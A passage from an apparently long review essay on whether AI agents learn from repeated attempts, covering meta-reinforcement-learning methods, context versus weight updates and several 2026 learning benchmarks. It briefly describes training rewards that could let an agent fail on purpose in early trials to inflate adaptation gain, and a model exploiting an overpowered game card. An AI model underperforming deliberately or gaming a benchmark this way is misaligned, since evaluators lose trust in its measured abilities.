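where R_n is the ordinary reward in trial n. Over three trials, the differences add up to R_3 because everything else cancels. The agent therefore can't profit from failing on purpose at the start, as it could if training rewarded adaptation gain.

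The cancellation is only exact without a discount, and Yang and colleagues used the same γ of 0.6 as LaMer. If the discount works as it does there, the objective at the start of an episode is

D_1 + 0.6 D_2 + 0.36 D_3 = 0.4 R_1 + 0.24 R_2 + 0.36 R_3

so the first trial still counts slightly more than the last. The two later trials together have 60% of the weight, compared with 49% in LaMer. (The formula as printed counts D_3 twice, which would favour the last trial more strongly.)

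MAGE also trains against a pool of opponents. In noughts and crosses, some opponents search ahead, some follow a fixed pattern and some play at random. The agent faces the same opponent throughout an episode and has to work out from its reflections how that opponent plays. Beating a random player is much easier than beating one that searches ahead, so training compares results only between episodes against the same type of opponent. When Yang and colleagues mixed the types within a comparison, success fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

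MAGE's experiments used Qwen3-4B and, unlike LaMer's, let the model reason at length before acting. The table shows the main results as percentages. Kuhn poker is a simplified form of poker with three cards.

| Method | Noughts and crosses | Kuhn poker | ALFWorld | Sokoban | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, untrained | 24.2 | 64.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 3.9 |
| GiGPO | 41.4 | 65.6 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
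| LaMer | 60.2 | 59.4 | 89.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| MAGE | 67.2 | 65.6 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 100 |

MAGE has the best score, or ties for it, in every environment. The Poker result is uninformative because the untrained model already scored close to the maximum possible, 65.6%. On Webshop, MAGE has a large lead, which held up on unfamiliar tasks, where it scored 96.1% and GiGPO scored 68.8%. In Sokoban, MAGE trained only on puzzles with two boxes and solved 46.1% of puzzles with three.

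It is hard to tell how much of this is adaptation in the final trial. Yang and colleagues label the table as performance in the final trial but define success rate as pass@k, which can only rise as an agent gets more trials. The number of trials also varies. MAGE reached 100% on Webshop by the fifth trial, but its ALFWorld figure is for ten trials.

The discrepancy in LaMer's results is more serious. In its original experiments it beat GiGPO on Webshop by 14 points, but here it trails by 9, and it also trails on Sokoban. The two sets of experiments differ in how much the model reasons and how long each trial may last, and LaMer's advantage apparently depends on details like these. Neither paper is enough to conclude that one reward is generally better for training language models.

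### Training on some games and testing on others

ORBIT is a better test of whether a model has learned to learn. Its agents play all three trials even if they win the first, and their reward is the number of trials they win. Rewards are not discounted between trials, and the agents are not prompted to reflect. The agents trained on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The test used two other games: a maze where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, where it guesses a hidden sequence.

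In the third trial, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 55% of mazes after ORBIT training, 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games and 22% without either. In Mastermind, the figures were 59%, 21% and 27%. These rates count only the third trial, so an agent that merely varied its guesses would get no credit for an earlier success. The ORBIT agent improved with each trial, while the agent from ordinary training levelled off or got worse.

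The agents had trained on Wordle, which, like Mastermind, involves guessing a hidden sequence from feedback. This overlap can't explain the gain on Mastermind by itself, because ordinary reinforcement learning also included Wordle and made the model worse at Mastermind. The difference between the two training methods must come largely from practising over several trials.

The agents began to reflect without being told to. In one maze, the ORBIT agent started its third trial by recounting how its earlier routes had failed, then chose a turn it had not tried and reached the goal. After failing the first trial, it visited an average of 4.7 new states in the second, compared with 4.1 for the agent from ordinary training and 1.6 for the untrained model. The ORBIT agent thus explored only slightly more than the agent from ordinary training, and its larger advantage in success probably came from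 making better use of what it found.

Larger models gained more, mainly in the third trial. This comparison used the version of each model that did best in that trial, which somewhat inflates the results. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 on the two test games after only 100 training updates with ORBIT.

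Training over several trials makes a large difference for small models, but models can improve between attempts without it. In the MAGE experiments, where the model could reason at length, Reflexion raised the untrained model's success in noughts and crosses from 3.9% to 24.2%. A frozen model can also benefit a great deal from experience when it works on related tasks in the same environment.

### Context, weights or both

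*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares learning in context with learning in the weights, using Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four benchmarks. The tasks from each benchmark shared an environment, which was a software project, a set of apps, a simulated science laboratory or a database. The researchers ran an agent through them in five different random orders.

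The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It could then learn from them and from further practice on the same task before moving on. The score therefore measures whether experience on earlier tasks helps with a new one, whereas the scores for LaMer and ORBIT measure improvement over retries of one task.

The agent adapted either in context, by receiving transcripts of its earlier attempts with their results, or in its weights, by training a small set of added weights with GRPO or SDPO. GRPO reinforces attempts that scored above their group's average. SDPO gives a copy of the model a successful attempt or feedback, then trains the agent to match the copy's predictions. The table gives success rates in percent. The in-context results use the best of four policies for choosing transcripts, which kept one successful attempt per task until space ran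 out.

| Adaptation | Software project | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, by SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone added 20.6 points to the mean, compared with 8.2 for GRPO alone. Combining them gave the highest mean, but its lead of 2.2 points over context alone is small relative to the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. Adding GRPO raised the mean under all four policies for choosing transcripts, but with three of them it helped in only 13 or 14 of the 20 task sequences.

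Agents with transcripts in context spent fewer steps exploring their environments. They searched the project's code less, surveyed the laboratory less and almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation. This is desirable, since an agent that already knows how an app works doesn't need to look it up again.

They also skipped checks that the new task required. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to test it. In one of the app tasks, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. One agent with transcripts found the bill and the three roommates, asked each of them for $31.25 instead of $29.75, and submitted without checking the amount.

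Adding GRPO restored many of these checks, and the agent still made fewer lookups. All 16 attempts at the electricity bill task then succeeded, up from 10. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning corrects habits that the transcripts encourage but the current task doesn't reward. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher success rate. In another database task, every agent failed, whether or not it tested its query, because the grader required a row order that the instructions didn't mention.

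The short task sequences may also have favoured transcripts in context over weight updates. An agent can use a transcript on the next task, but it needs more practice to benefit from gradual weight updates. The database environment had 44 tasks, twice as many as any other, and was the only one where GRPO alone slightly beat the best transcript policy.

### Whether context can replace weight updates

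In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, presents and then rejects an argument for relying on context instead of weight updates. The argument is that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so slow learning in training matters little if the model learns quickly within a session. People often say that a new employee needs six months to become useful. If a model's context could hold those six months of experience, nobody would need to update its weights.

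Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks scaling up existing systems will be enough to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". In the same article, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more limited claim that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. This claim could be true whether or not context can replace weight updates.

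Patel's first objection is that companies train models on tasks that thousands of copies can attempt in identical simulations, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a business this way. The ability to learn in context would therefore have to carry over from short simulated tasks to long real ones. He doubts it will, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. AdA's results support this doubt, since it stopped improving after 13 trials until DeepMind trained it on longer episodes.

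His other objection is that whatever a model learns in context is lost unless it gets back into the weights. He argues that a store of context that keeps growing with every user is impractical, and that people instead compress what they experience, which helps them generalise. He also thinks it wasteful that 30–50% of an AI company's computation goes into serving users without improving the model. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck.

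"Lost" is too strong, since a harness can save notes and give them to other copies of the model. But context space is limited, and the largest contexts that Transformer describes hold about 2 million tokens. Spread over the roughly 125 working days in six months, that is 16,000 tokens a day, half of what ORBIT allowed for three trials of a small game. A model would have to condense its experience heavily, and repeatedly rewriting the same text can go wrong, as it did when GEPA lost its financial skills.

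Updating a model's weights can overwrite old knowledge, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and a model that learned from every user would also learn from malicious ones. Amodei and his colleague Sholto Douglas expect continual learning to be solved, and Douglas predicted this for 2026, but neither is quoted as saying that context will make weight updates unnecessary. Some designs combine context with weight updates. Google's Titans, for example, keeps the main model frozen but has a small memory module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens.

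The best method may depend on what there is to learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested Qwen3-8B on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA learned the changed facts better than any other method because it could write them into the prompt. However, the model became less accurate on facts that had stayed the same.

In another test, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Each report contains only a faint signal, so the model had to learn from several years of reports. GEPA wrote generic advice about financial analysis, and accuracy on later years fell. A method that trained the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version reached about 62% on later years, up from roughly 50% before training. A weak pattern spread over many long documents is much harder to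 write down than a changed fact, which fits in a sentence. But the experiments used a single small model, and a larger one might write better notes.

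## How to tell learning from prior knowledge and luck

An agent's score can rise over repeated attempts without the agent learning anything. It may already have known what it seemed to discover, or one of its attempts may have succeeded by chance. It may also have picked up details of its practice tasks that are useless anywhere else. In 2026, several groups built tests to rule out these explanations. Their results show that some leading models improve with experience, though the amount varies greatly between tasks.

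### Prior knowledge

A task that looks new to a researcher may be familiar to the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an example from Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before it made a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Claude Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, although his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

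Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, tried to remove this advantage by writing 20 text games with new rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, working hard doesn't get the player promoted, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps. The agent is given a goal and a list of possible actions, and must work out the rules from the game's replies. Ten of the games repeat exactly from trial to trial. In the other ten, the rules stay the same but the characters, objects or layout change, so an agent can't simply repeat the moves that worked last time.

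An episode has five trials in 15 of the games and ten in the five hardest. The design has three episodes per game, each starting with an empty memory. *Learning gain* is the average score over the last trials minus the average over the first, using two trials at each end of a five-trial episode and three at each end of a ten-trial one. The five hardest games make up half of the overall result. The table shows the best human players and seven of the 11 models, which all used the same harness, OpenCode.

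| Player | Best trial | Average trial | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

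All 11 models improved, but their transcripts show differences in how they did it. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and learns his tastes from what he refuses. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu, while Kimi K3 used each refusal to decide which property of the food to test next.

Li, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the best people outperform the best model, but this is true only for the single best trial. They also used that measure to choose the best people. Opus 5.5 has a higher average than any human group, and its best trial beats the top three people's average of 79.1.

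Learning gain also has a flaw, because it penalises an agent that learns everything it needs from one trial. Suppose one agent scores 0 in its first trial and 100 in the next four, while another scores 0 three times and then 100 twice. The fast learner's gain is 100 − 50 = 50, and the slow learner's is 100.

### Luck and repeated attempts

A chart of the best result so far rises with more attempts even for a fixed policy, as pass@k does. For example, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time has a 58% chance of at least one success in 17 attempts.

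*Learn2Play Bench* includes a control agent that forgets everything between trials. With Kimi K3, this agent's best trial averaged 54.7 and its typical trial 31.9. Variation between trials alone produced this roughly 23-point gap. The agent's learning gain was +0.3, close to the expected zero.

With Claude Opus 5, however, the forgetful agent's gain was −5.1 points. An agent with no memory can't get worse through practice, so this must be due to chance or to the changing games, which may have become harder in later trials. Gains of about five points can therefore appear without any learning. When the same two models could reread the full record of earlier trials, they gained 16.9 and 11.4 points, well beyond that range.

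Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, using models that control a two-armed robot. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The 18 tasks include inserting a key, pouring a liquid and stacking blocks. After each attempt, the model revises a workspace of code, tools and notes, while its weights stay fixed. It gets up to 17 attempts and stops at its first success. The task then counts as solved, so the number of solved tasks can never fall, and luck alone would make it rise.

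On six of the tasks, removing the history that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had built up lowered its success rate in the later rounds from 41.7% to 8.3%. Six tasks is a small sample, but the drop is large enough to suggest that most of the late successes depended on that history.

The model had no workspace and could not run programs in the baseline attempt, but it had both from the start of the practice rounds. An improvement at that point could have come from the new tools instead of from experience, so self-improvement was examined over the practice rounds only.

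### Poor exploration or poor use of evidence

When a score stays flat, the agent may have failed to gather useful information, or it may have gathered the information and failed to use it. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces seven text-game environments designed to separate these two failures. In each one, the agent works through a sequence of related tasks that share a hidden pattern, called the *latent*, which the experimenter knows and can change.

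In the number-guessing environment, the agent has to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000. An agent that keeps halving the range needs about nine guesses on average. But in one version the target is always 137 or 793. An agent that notices this can try one and then the other, averaging 1.5 guesses if both are equally common. In Mittal and colleagues' example, the agent takes nine turns on the first task and one on the tenth.

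The experimenter can change how much knowing the latent helps. If there are two possible targets between 1 and 1,000, knowing them saves about 7.5 guesses per task. If there are ten possible targets between 1 and 100, knowing them saves only about three, and the agent needs many more tasks to discover them all.

To separate exploration from exploitation, Mittal and colleagues let one agent play the first K tasks, then hand its whole history to another agent, which plays the rest. If agent A explores and agent B exploits, the result is the reward from the tasks after the hand-off:

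R_tail(A → B) = r_(K+1) + … + r_N

where r_i is the reward on task i and N is the number of tasks. A comparison of two agents keeps one role fixed, with a reference agent C in it:

exploration gain of B over A = R_tail(B → C) − R_tail(A → C)

exploitation gain of B over A = R_tail(C → B) − R_tail(C → A)

For example, in the four-lever task, let A be the policy that always pulls lever 1, and B the adaptive agent that remembers both successes and failures. The hand-off comes after two of the four trials. The table gives the expected reward from the last two trials.

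| | A exploits | B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| A explores | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| B explores | 0.5 | 1.75 |

B is the better explorer, because it tries two levers where A tries only one. B's exploration gain is 0.5 if B also plays the last two trials, but 0 if A plays them, because A ignores what B found. B's exploitation gain is 0.75 after A has explored and 1.25 after B has. The total difference between the agents, 1.25, can therefore be split into 0.5 for exploration and 0.75 for exploitation, or into 0 and 1.25. Mittal and colleagues report the gains with each agent as the reference, which is wise because the split depends on which one is used.

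They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found three ways in which the models failed to adapt:

- *Adaptation neglect*: the model doesn't look for a pattern across tasks. In number guessing, it would start a new search from the full range every time.
- *Adaptation breakdown*: the model recognises the pattern but doesn't act on it reliably. It might remark that 137 keeps coming up, then guess 500.
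- *Adaptation miscalibration*: the model relies too heavily on information it has been told, and does worse at the task as a result.

None of these three models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the failures may be less common now. It is still useful to distinguish neglect from breakdown, because a hint that a pattern exists could help with neglect but would do little for breakdown.

Mittal and colleagues also trained models on whole sequences of tasks with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The improvement carried over to new latents and to environments not seen in training, much as ORBIT's did. Both exploration and exploitation improved, and which contributed more depended on the environment.

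Unexpectedly, training that revealed only whether the model had succeeded transferred more reliably to other conditions than training that revealed the correct answer after every task. A plausible reason is that a model that always receives the answer doesn't need to practise finding it.

### Right answers without evidence

In some tests of learning, an agent answers questions about the world it has explored. A correct answer may come from training data or a guess, so *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) requires the agent to show where it learned each fact.

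Their test uses Outer Wilds, a 2019 video game set in a small solar system. The sun explodes about 22 minutes into each trial, everything resets, and the player keeps only what they have learned. Progress depends on this knowledge. For example, an electrical layer blocks the way to a planet's core, but a player can get through the layer by climbing inside a jellyfish.

After every trial, the agent answers 164 questions about the game. For each answer, it must cite the trial, the video frames and the position where it found the evidence. A program checks that the frames exist and that the position matches the recording. Two language models then judge whether the answer is correct and whether the cited frames support it.

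Over eight trials, the number of questions that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered correctly rose from 24 (14.6%) to 44 (26.8%). Two judges assessed the evidence for those 44 answers. GPT-6.1 Sol itself was the stricter judge and accepted the evidence for 26 of them (59%), while the other judge accepted it for 68%. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore doesn't seem to have favoured its own work.

The gap between correct answers and supported ones was widest for questions about timing and the story. The agent got three of the six questions about timing, such as how long it takes for the sun to explode, right but gave acceptable evidence for none of them. It gave acceptable evidence for two of its six correct answers about the story, and for ten of its 14 correct answers about who or what something is.

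An agent may have learned an answer even if the frames it cites don't support it. It may have seen the evidence but cited the wrong frames. The duration of a trial is also hard to prove with a few frames, even for an agent that has been through eight trials. Alternatively, the model may have known some answers beforehand, because the game and its fan-written wiki are public.

After the third trial, the agent found no new entries in the game's log of rumours, but the number of places it had visited rose from 44 to 57, and 21 answers became correct. Twelve of those answers cited only evidence from earlier trials. The agent had apparently recorded this evidence without understanding its significance, so counting only new discoveries would have missed this learning.

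The scoring rule adds a point for a correct answer with support, subtracts one for a correct answer without support, and gives zero for a wrong answer. An agent that invents evidence for a false answer therefore scores higher than one that guesses correctly, so the separate counts of each outcome are more useful than the combined score.

### Gains that do not transfer

An agent that has learned from practice should also do better in situations it has not practised. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with chess, Go on a small board, the board game Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. The model keeps a collection of notes, strategies and Python programs, and starts every game with only this collection in its context. After each round of practice games, it reviews the results and revises the collection.

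In the harder version of chess, each round has 16 practice games, 12 *held-out* games against opponents of the same strength, and another 12 against stronger ones. The model never sees the moves or results of held-out games when it revises its collection. A win scores 100 points, a draw 50 and a loss 0.

After 20 rounds of practice, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 had the highest scores. On held-out games against opponents of the same strength, Fable 5 rose from 37.5 to 73.3 and Opus 5 from 25.0 to 66.4. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from almost 0 to 36.9, a similar gain. Several other models hardly changed, and a few got worse. The later scores are averages over the last five rounds. The starting scores come from only 12 games, so a single win is worth 8 points, but such a small sample can't explain gains of more than 35.

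Improvement against stronger opponents was generally smaller or less consistent. In Go, Fable 5 rose from 20 to 80 against opponents of the same strength and from 0 to 50 against stronger ones. There were exceptions. In Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained more against stronger opponents (50 points) than against ordinary ones (37.5 points).

The method can also fail suddenly. Opus 5 improved a lot at Go, but in the last round it made a mistake in one of its own programs and its score collapsed.

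Singh and colleagues define *plasticity* as the gain in held-out score divided by what the learning cost, including the practice games and the revisions. Dividing by total cost would penalise a model for continuing to practise after it had stopped improving, so they first estimate when improvement levels off. They fit a curve to the scores:

Ŝ(C) = S_0 + A × C^h / (C^h + C_50^h)

where C is the money spent so far, S_0 is the starting score, A is the total rise, C_50 is the cost of half that rise and h sets the shape. The curve completes 90% of the rise at C = 9^(1/h) × C_50, which is nine times the half-way cost if h = 1 and three times if h = 2. Plasticity is the fitted gain at the first round past that point, divided by the cost up to then. If 90% of the fitted rise comes to less than 10 points, the value is zero.

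Averaged over chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, compared with 233 for Opus 5, 57 for Fable 5 and 14 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 reached the highest level but cost far more per point than GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. These figures depend on what companies charge, so a price cut would raise a model's measured plasticity even if the model learned in the same way.

To find out why learning failed, Singh and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge for each mistake whether the collection contained something relevant and whether the agent had used it. Agents with low plasticity often left relevant notes and programs unused, while those with high plasticity usually used them but sometimes made the mistake anyway. This resembles the difference between neglect and breakdown in *LatentGym*, although the evidence here is only a correlation.

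Testing on held-out games rules out memorisation of the practice games, but not prior knowledge. A model that knows a lot about chess programming could write a better program without playing at all. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of experience from that of the computation used to build tools. They could separate the two by giving a model the same budget for revisions but no practice games.

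The robot experiments also tested transfer. When Li, Yu and colleagues froze the workspaces and moved the objects to new positions, the models succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts. In three cases, models also reached their first success earlier when they started with a workspace from a different task. These results suggest that the code and notes in the workspaces were useful beyond the scene where the model had written them.

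### Whether leading models improve with practice

The best-known test of learning from experience found no improvement when it launched in July 2026. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes the test, which was run by Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a game about exploring a wilderness. The part used in the test has 21 objectives, and one trial takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models had the rulebook, could look up cards and were encouraged to take notes. They knew that only the last fifth of their trials would count.

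Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same throughout 30 trials, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player achieved. They were bad at managing "fatigue", a mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, compared with 0.6 for the experienced player and 3.5 for random play.

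The models also explored very little. A player chooses a deck before each trial, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but every model used a single type in at least half of its practice trials.

When Epoch gave the models a strategy guide, their scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. The guide gave them the kind of information an expert explorer would pass on, so the small gain indicates that the models were poor at using evidence as well as finding it. A more detailed guide that Epoch wrote later helped more, so part of the problem was the original advice.

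Since late July, Epoch has used a better measure of learning, which it explains in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*:

learning score = best of the last two trials out of ten − best of two trials with no practice

Both terms in the measure take the better of two results, so luck raises them equally. In the control run, the model is told that it has only two trials, so it has no reason to sacrifice them for exploration. The measure therefore avoids the ambiguity in adaptation gain.

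At first, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without it in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The gain of five is the best result from several models and settings, so chance may have inflated it somewhat, but it is still a large change in three months.

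GPT-6 Astra did even better in absolute terms, but in a way Epoch AI did not want to measure. According to Epoch's page on Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's developers, Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card that let it avoid much of the difficulty created by fatigue and travel. Epoch has since banned the card, although its best human player had used it too.

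The ban is reasonable for a test of broad skill at the game, but finding out through play that one card is extremely strong would still be learning from experience. A perfect score can't show whether Astra found this out by practising or by reading the list of cards, so the comparison with an unpractised run matters.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares every result with that of the same system when it forgets everything after each task. *Gain* is the system's reward with its memory kept minus its reward with its memory wiped. The benchmark covers six kinds of work: fixing software, monitoring radio signals, analysing disease data, querying databases, playing poker and forecasting sales. The tasks in each sequence share something an agent can learn, such as the layout of a codebase or the weaknesses of a poker opponent.

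All 12 systems listed on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* in late November 2026 had a positive average gain. On a scale where 0 is the memoryless version's score and 1 is a reference ceiling, the highest gain was 0.241, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The list includes no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show whether the latest models learn more.

### Why the results differ

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to improve at Earthborne Rangers, but it and every other model tested had a positive gain in *Continual Learning Bench*. Task novelty doesn't explain this difference well. Language models are familiar with databases and software, but every model also improved at the games in *Learn2Play Bench*, which are at least as new to them as Earthborne Rangers.

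Feedback is a better explanation. A *Learn2Play Bench* game lists the available actions, responds to each one and gives a score after every trial. Many of its rules fit in a sentence. In Earthborne Rangers, the model has to discover which objectives count, and the effects of a bad deck choice may not show until hours later. In a database, the agent can use a fact such as a column name as soon as it finds it. But this explanation is still a guess, because nobody has changed only the feedback in one of these games.

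The evidence about memory design is more direct. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on *Continual Learning Bench* with five ways of keeping its experience. The last column comes from one of the six kinds of work.

| Memory | Average reward | Average gain | Cost | Gain on one kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 | 26.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 | 14.0 |
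| Notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 | 12.2 |
| Codex, a coding harness | 0.057 | 0.120 | $27.21 | 13.1 |
| ACE, a playbook of advice | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 | 0.02 |

The same model learned anywhere from almost nothing to a great deal on the same work, depending on its memory. The full history had the highest reward, while ACE was the most expensive and had the smallest gain. Mem0 had a higher gain than the full history but a lower reward, presumably because it did worse when it couldn't use its memory. Like adaptation gain, this measure of gain can favour a system that starts out weak.

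Li, Qiu and colleagues also found that, with Kimi K3, rereading complete histories matched or beat every other memory method they tried, including summaries, on all their measures. They explain that a summary can turn a mistaken conclusion into a rule. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent failed with a single combination and then told itself to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

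Full histories don't always work best. With Opus 5, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between trials averaged 51.3, compared with 48.2 for full histories. LaMer's small model, which was trained on retries, did better with short reflections than with transcripts. A model may need to be fairly strong to find what matters in a long record, or it may need training to write a good summary.

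Scores on Earthborne Rangers also depend on how the harness manages memory. When the record of a run grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. Epoch found that waiting longer to do this lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and raised Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. These changes equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most leading models gained from eight practice trials. The harness can affect scores outside board games too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

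Generality Labs, a firm that audits benchmarks, criticised Epoch's set-up for this reason. It found that the models' notes contained unresolved contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes, and suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers good note-taking part of what it wants to measure. A low score on its test can therefore mean that a model takes poor notes. *Continual Learning Exam* concludes that continual learning remains a key challenge for current harnesses, which, read broadly, implies that its agents share this weakness.

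That benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), simulates office work in which an agent's earlier actions affect the later stages of a task. It tests the model and its harness together, so its results can't show which of them caused a failure.

When Epoch launched its test, each model had only one to three runs, so noise between runs could have hidden a small improvement, but it doesn't explain why there was no large one. Epoch soon moved to at least ten runs per model and still found learning scores of zero or below. It has since reduced the number to five so that it can run more kinds of experiment, so a difference of one objective between the newer models may mean little.

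The evidence is strongest for *model generation*, because several groups ran the same test on different models. Singh and colleagues ran 40 rounds of NetHack and compared average scores in the first few rounds with those in the last few. Scores rose from about 700 to 730 for Opus 4.8, from 1,500 to 1,900 for Opus 5, and from 2,000 to 6,000 for Opus 5.5. Three successive OpenAI models show a similar pattern in the robot tasks. Of the tasks they failed in the first practice round, GPT-5.6 Sol later solved one of 18, GPT-6 Sol seven of 18, and GPT-6.1 Sol eight of 14. These counts exclude tasks solved in the first round, so they don't just reflect a better start.

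Even so, a newer model doesn't improve at everything, and an older one may improve a lot at some things. The table compares three models across four tests.

| Model | *Learn2Play Bench*, learning gain | Chess, held-out score | NetHack score | Robot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +14.5 | 0 to 36.9 | 570 to 420 | 1 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +21.3 | 25.0 to 66.4 | 1,500 to 1,900 | not tested |
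| Claude Opus 5.5 | +23.0 | not tested | 2,000 to 6,000 | 13 of 18 |

Opus 5.5 improved in all three tests it took here, and also at Earthborne Rangers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest plasticity of any model at board games, but it got worse at NetHack and learned almost nothing with the robot. Someone who saw only its chess results would badly overestimate how well it learns elsewhere.

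## What a test with limited attempts can show about a general-purpose agent

An adaptive agent's score depends on how much it has learned by the time of the test, so a test with few attempts doesn't show how well it will perform after many more. Suppose a company tests its robot cook with three dinners in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the third is mediocre. The company knows how well the robot cooked after two practice dinners, but not how well it will cook after a thousand, and a customer may keep the robot for years.

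### The argument and its premises

The argument against treating a test score as an upper limit has three premises:

1. A test measures an agent's performance after a stated amount of experience.
2. In use, the agent may gain more experience than that.
3. Its score may then rise by an amount that its early attempts don't predict.

The score after m trials, S_m, is an upper limit only if S_n is no higher than S_m for every n above m. In the four-lever task, S_1 is not an upper limit for the adaptive agent, which scores the same as a fixed policy in the first trial but, unlike the fixed policy, improves in later trials.

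This conclusion is only that the score may rise, and other information can still establish an upper limit. For example, a fixed policy can't improve on its first-trial average, and no agent without prior knowledge can beat k/4 in the four-lever task. But establishing the first limit requires knowledge of the agent, and establishing the second requires knowledge of the task, which a test score alone doesn't provide.

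The first premise describes good practice more than common practice. An agent's experience depends on the number of trials, the length of each one, what its memory keeps and what feedback it gets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they object that many evaluations allow a single submission and a modest number of tokens, then report one score. A larger token budget lets a model think and act for longer within a trial, and another trial lets it use the results of the last one. Either can raise the score above the one reported.

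The second premise is already true of some products. Shivam describes in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* how Microsoft is adding "procedural memory" to its agent software, so that agents keep successful ways of doing a task. Google's Dream-RSI turns the record of an earlier search for solutions into a simulator, where an agent can test new search strategies without repeating the original work. Neither approach requires changing the underlying model.

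*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) supports the third premise. It compares five agents on series of research tasks, once with their state kept between tasks and once with a reset after each. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best with resets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained so much from keeping its state that it nearly caught up with them, which an evaluator could not have predicted from its scores with resets. Agents that kept their state usually found useful solutions earlier, but the size and duration of this lead varied between agents. The measured benefit of experience therefore also depends on when the evaluator stops measuring.

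### How scores change with the budget

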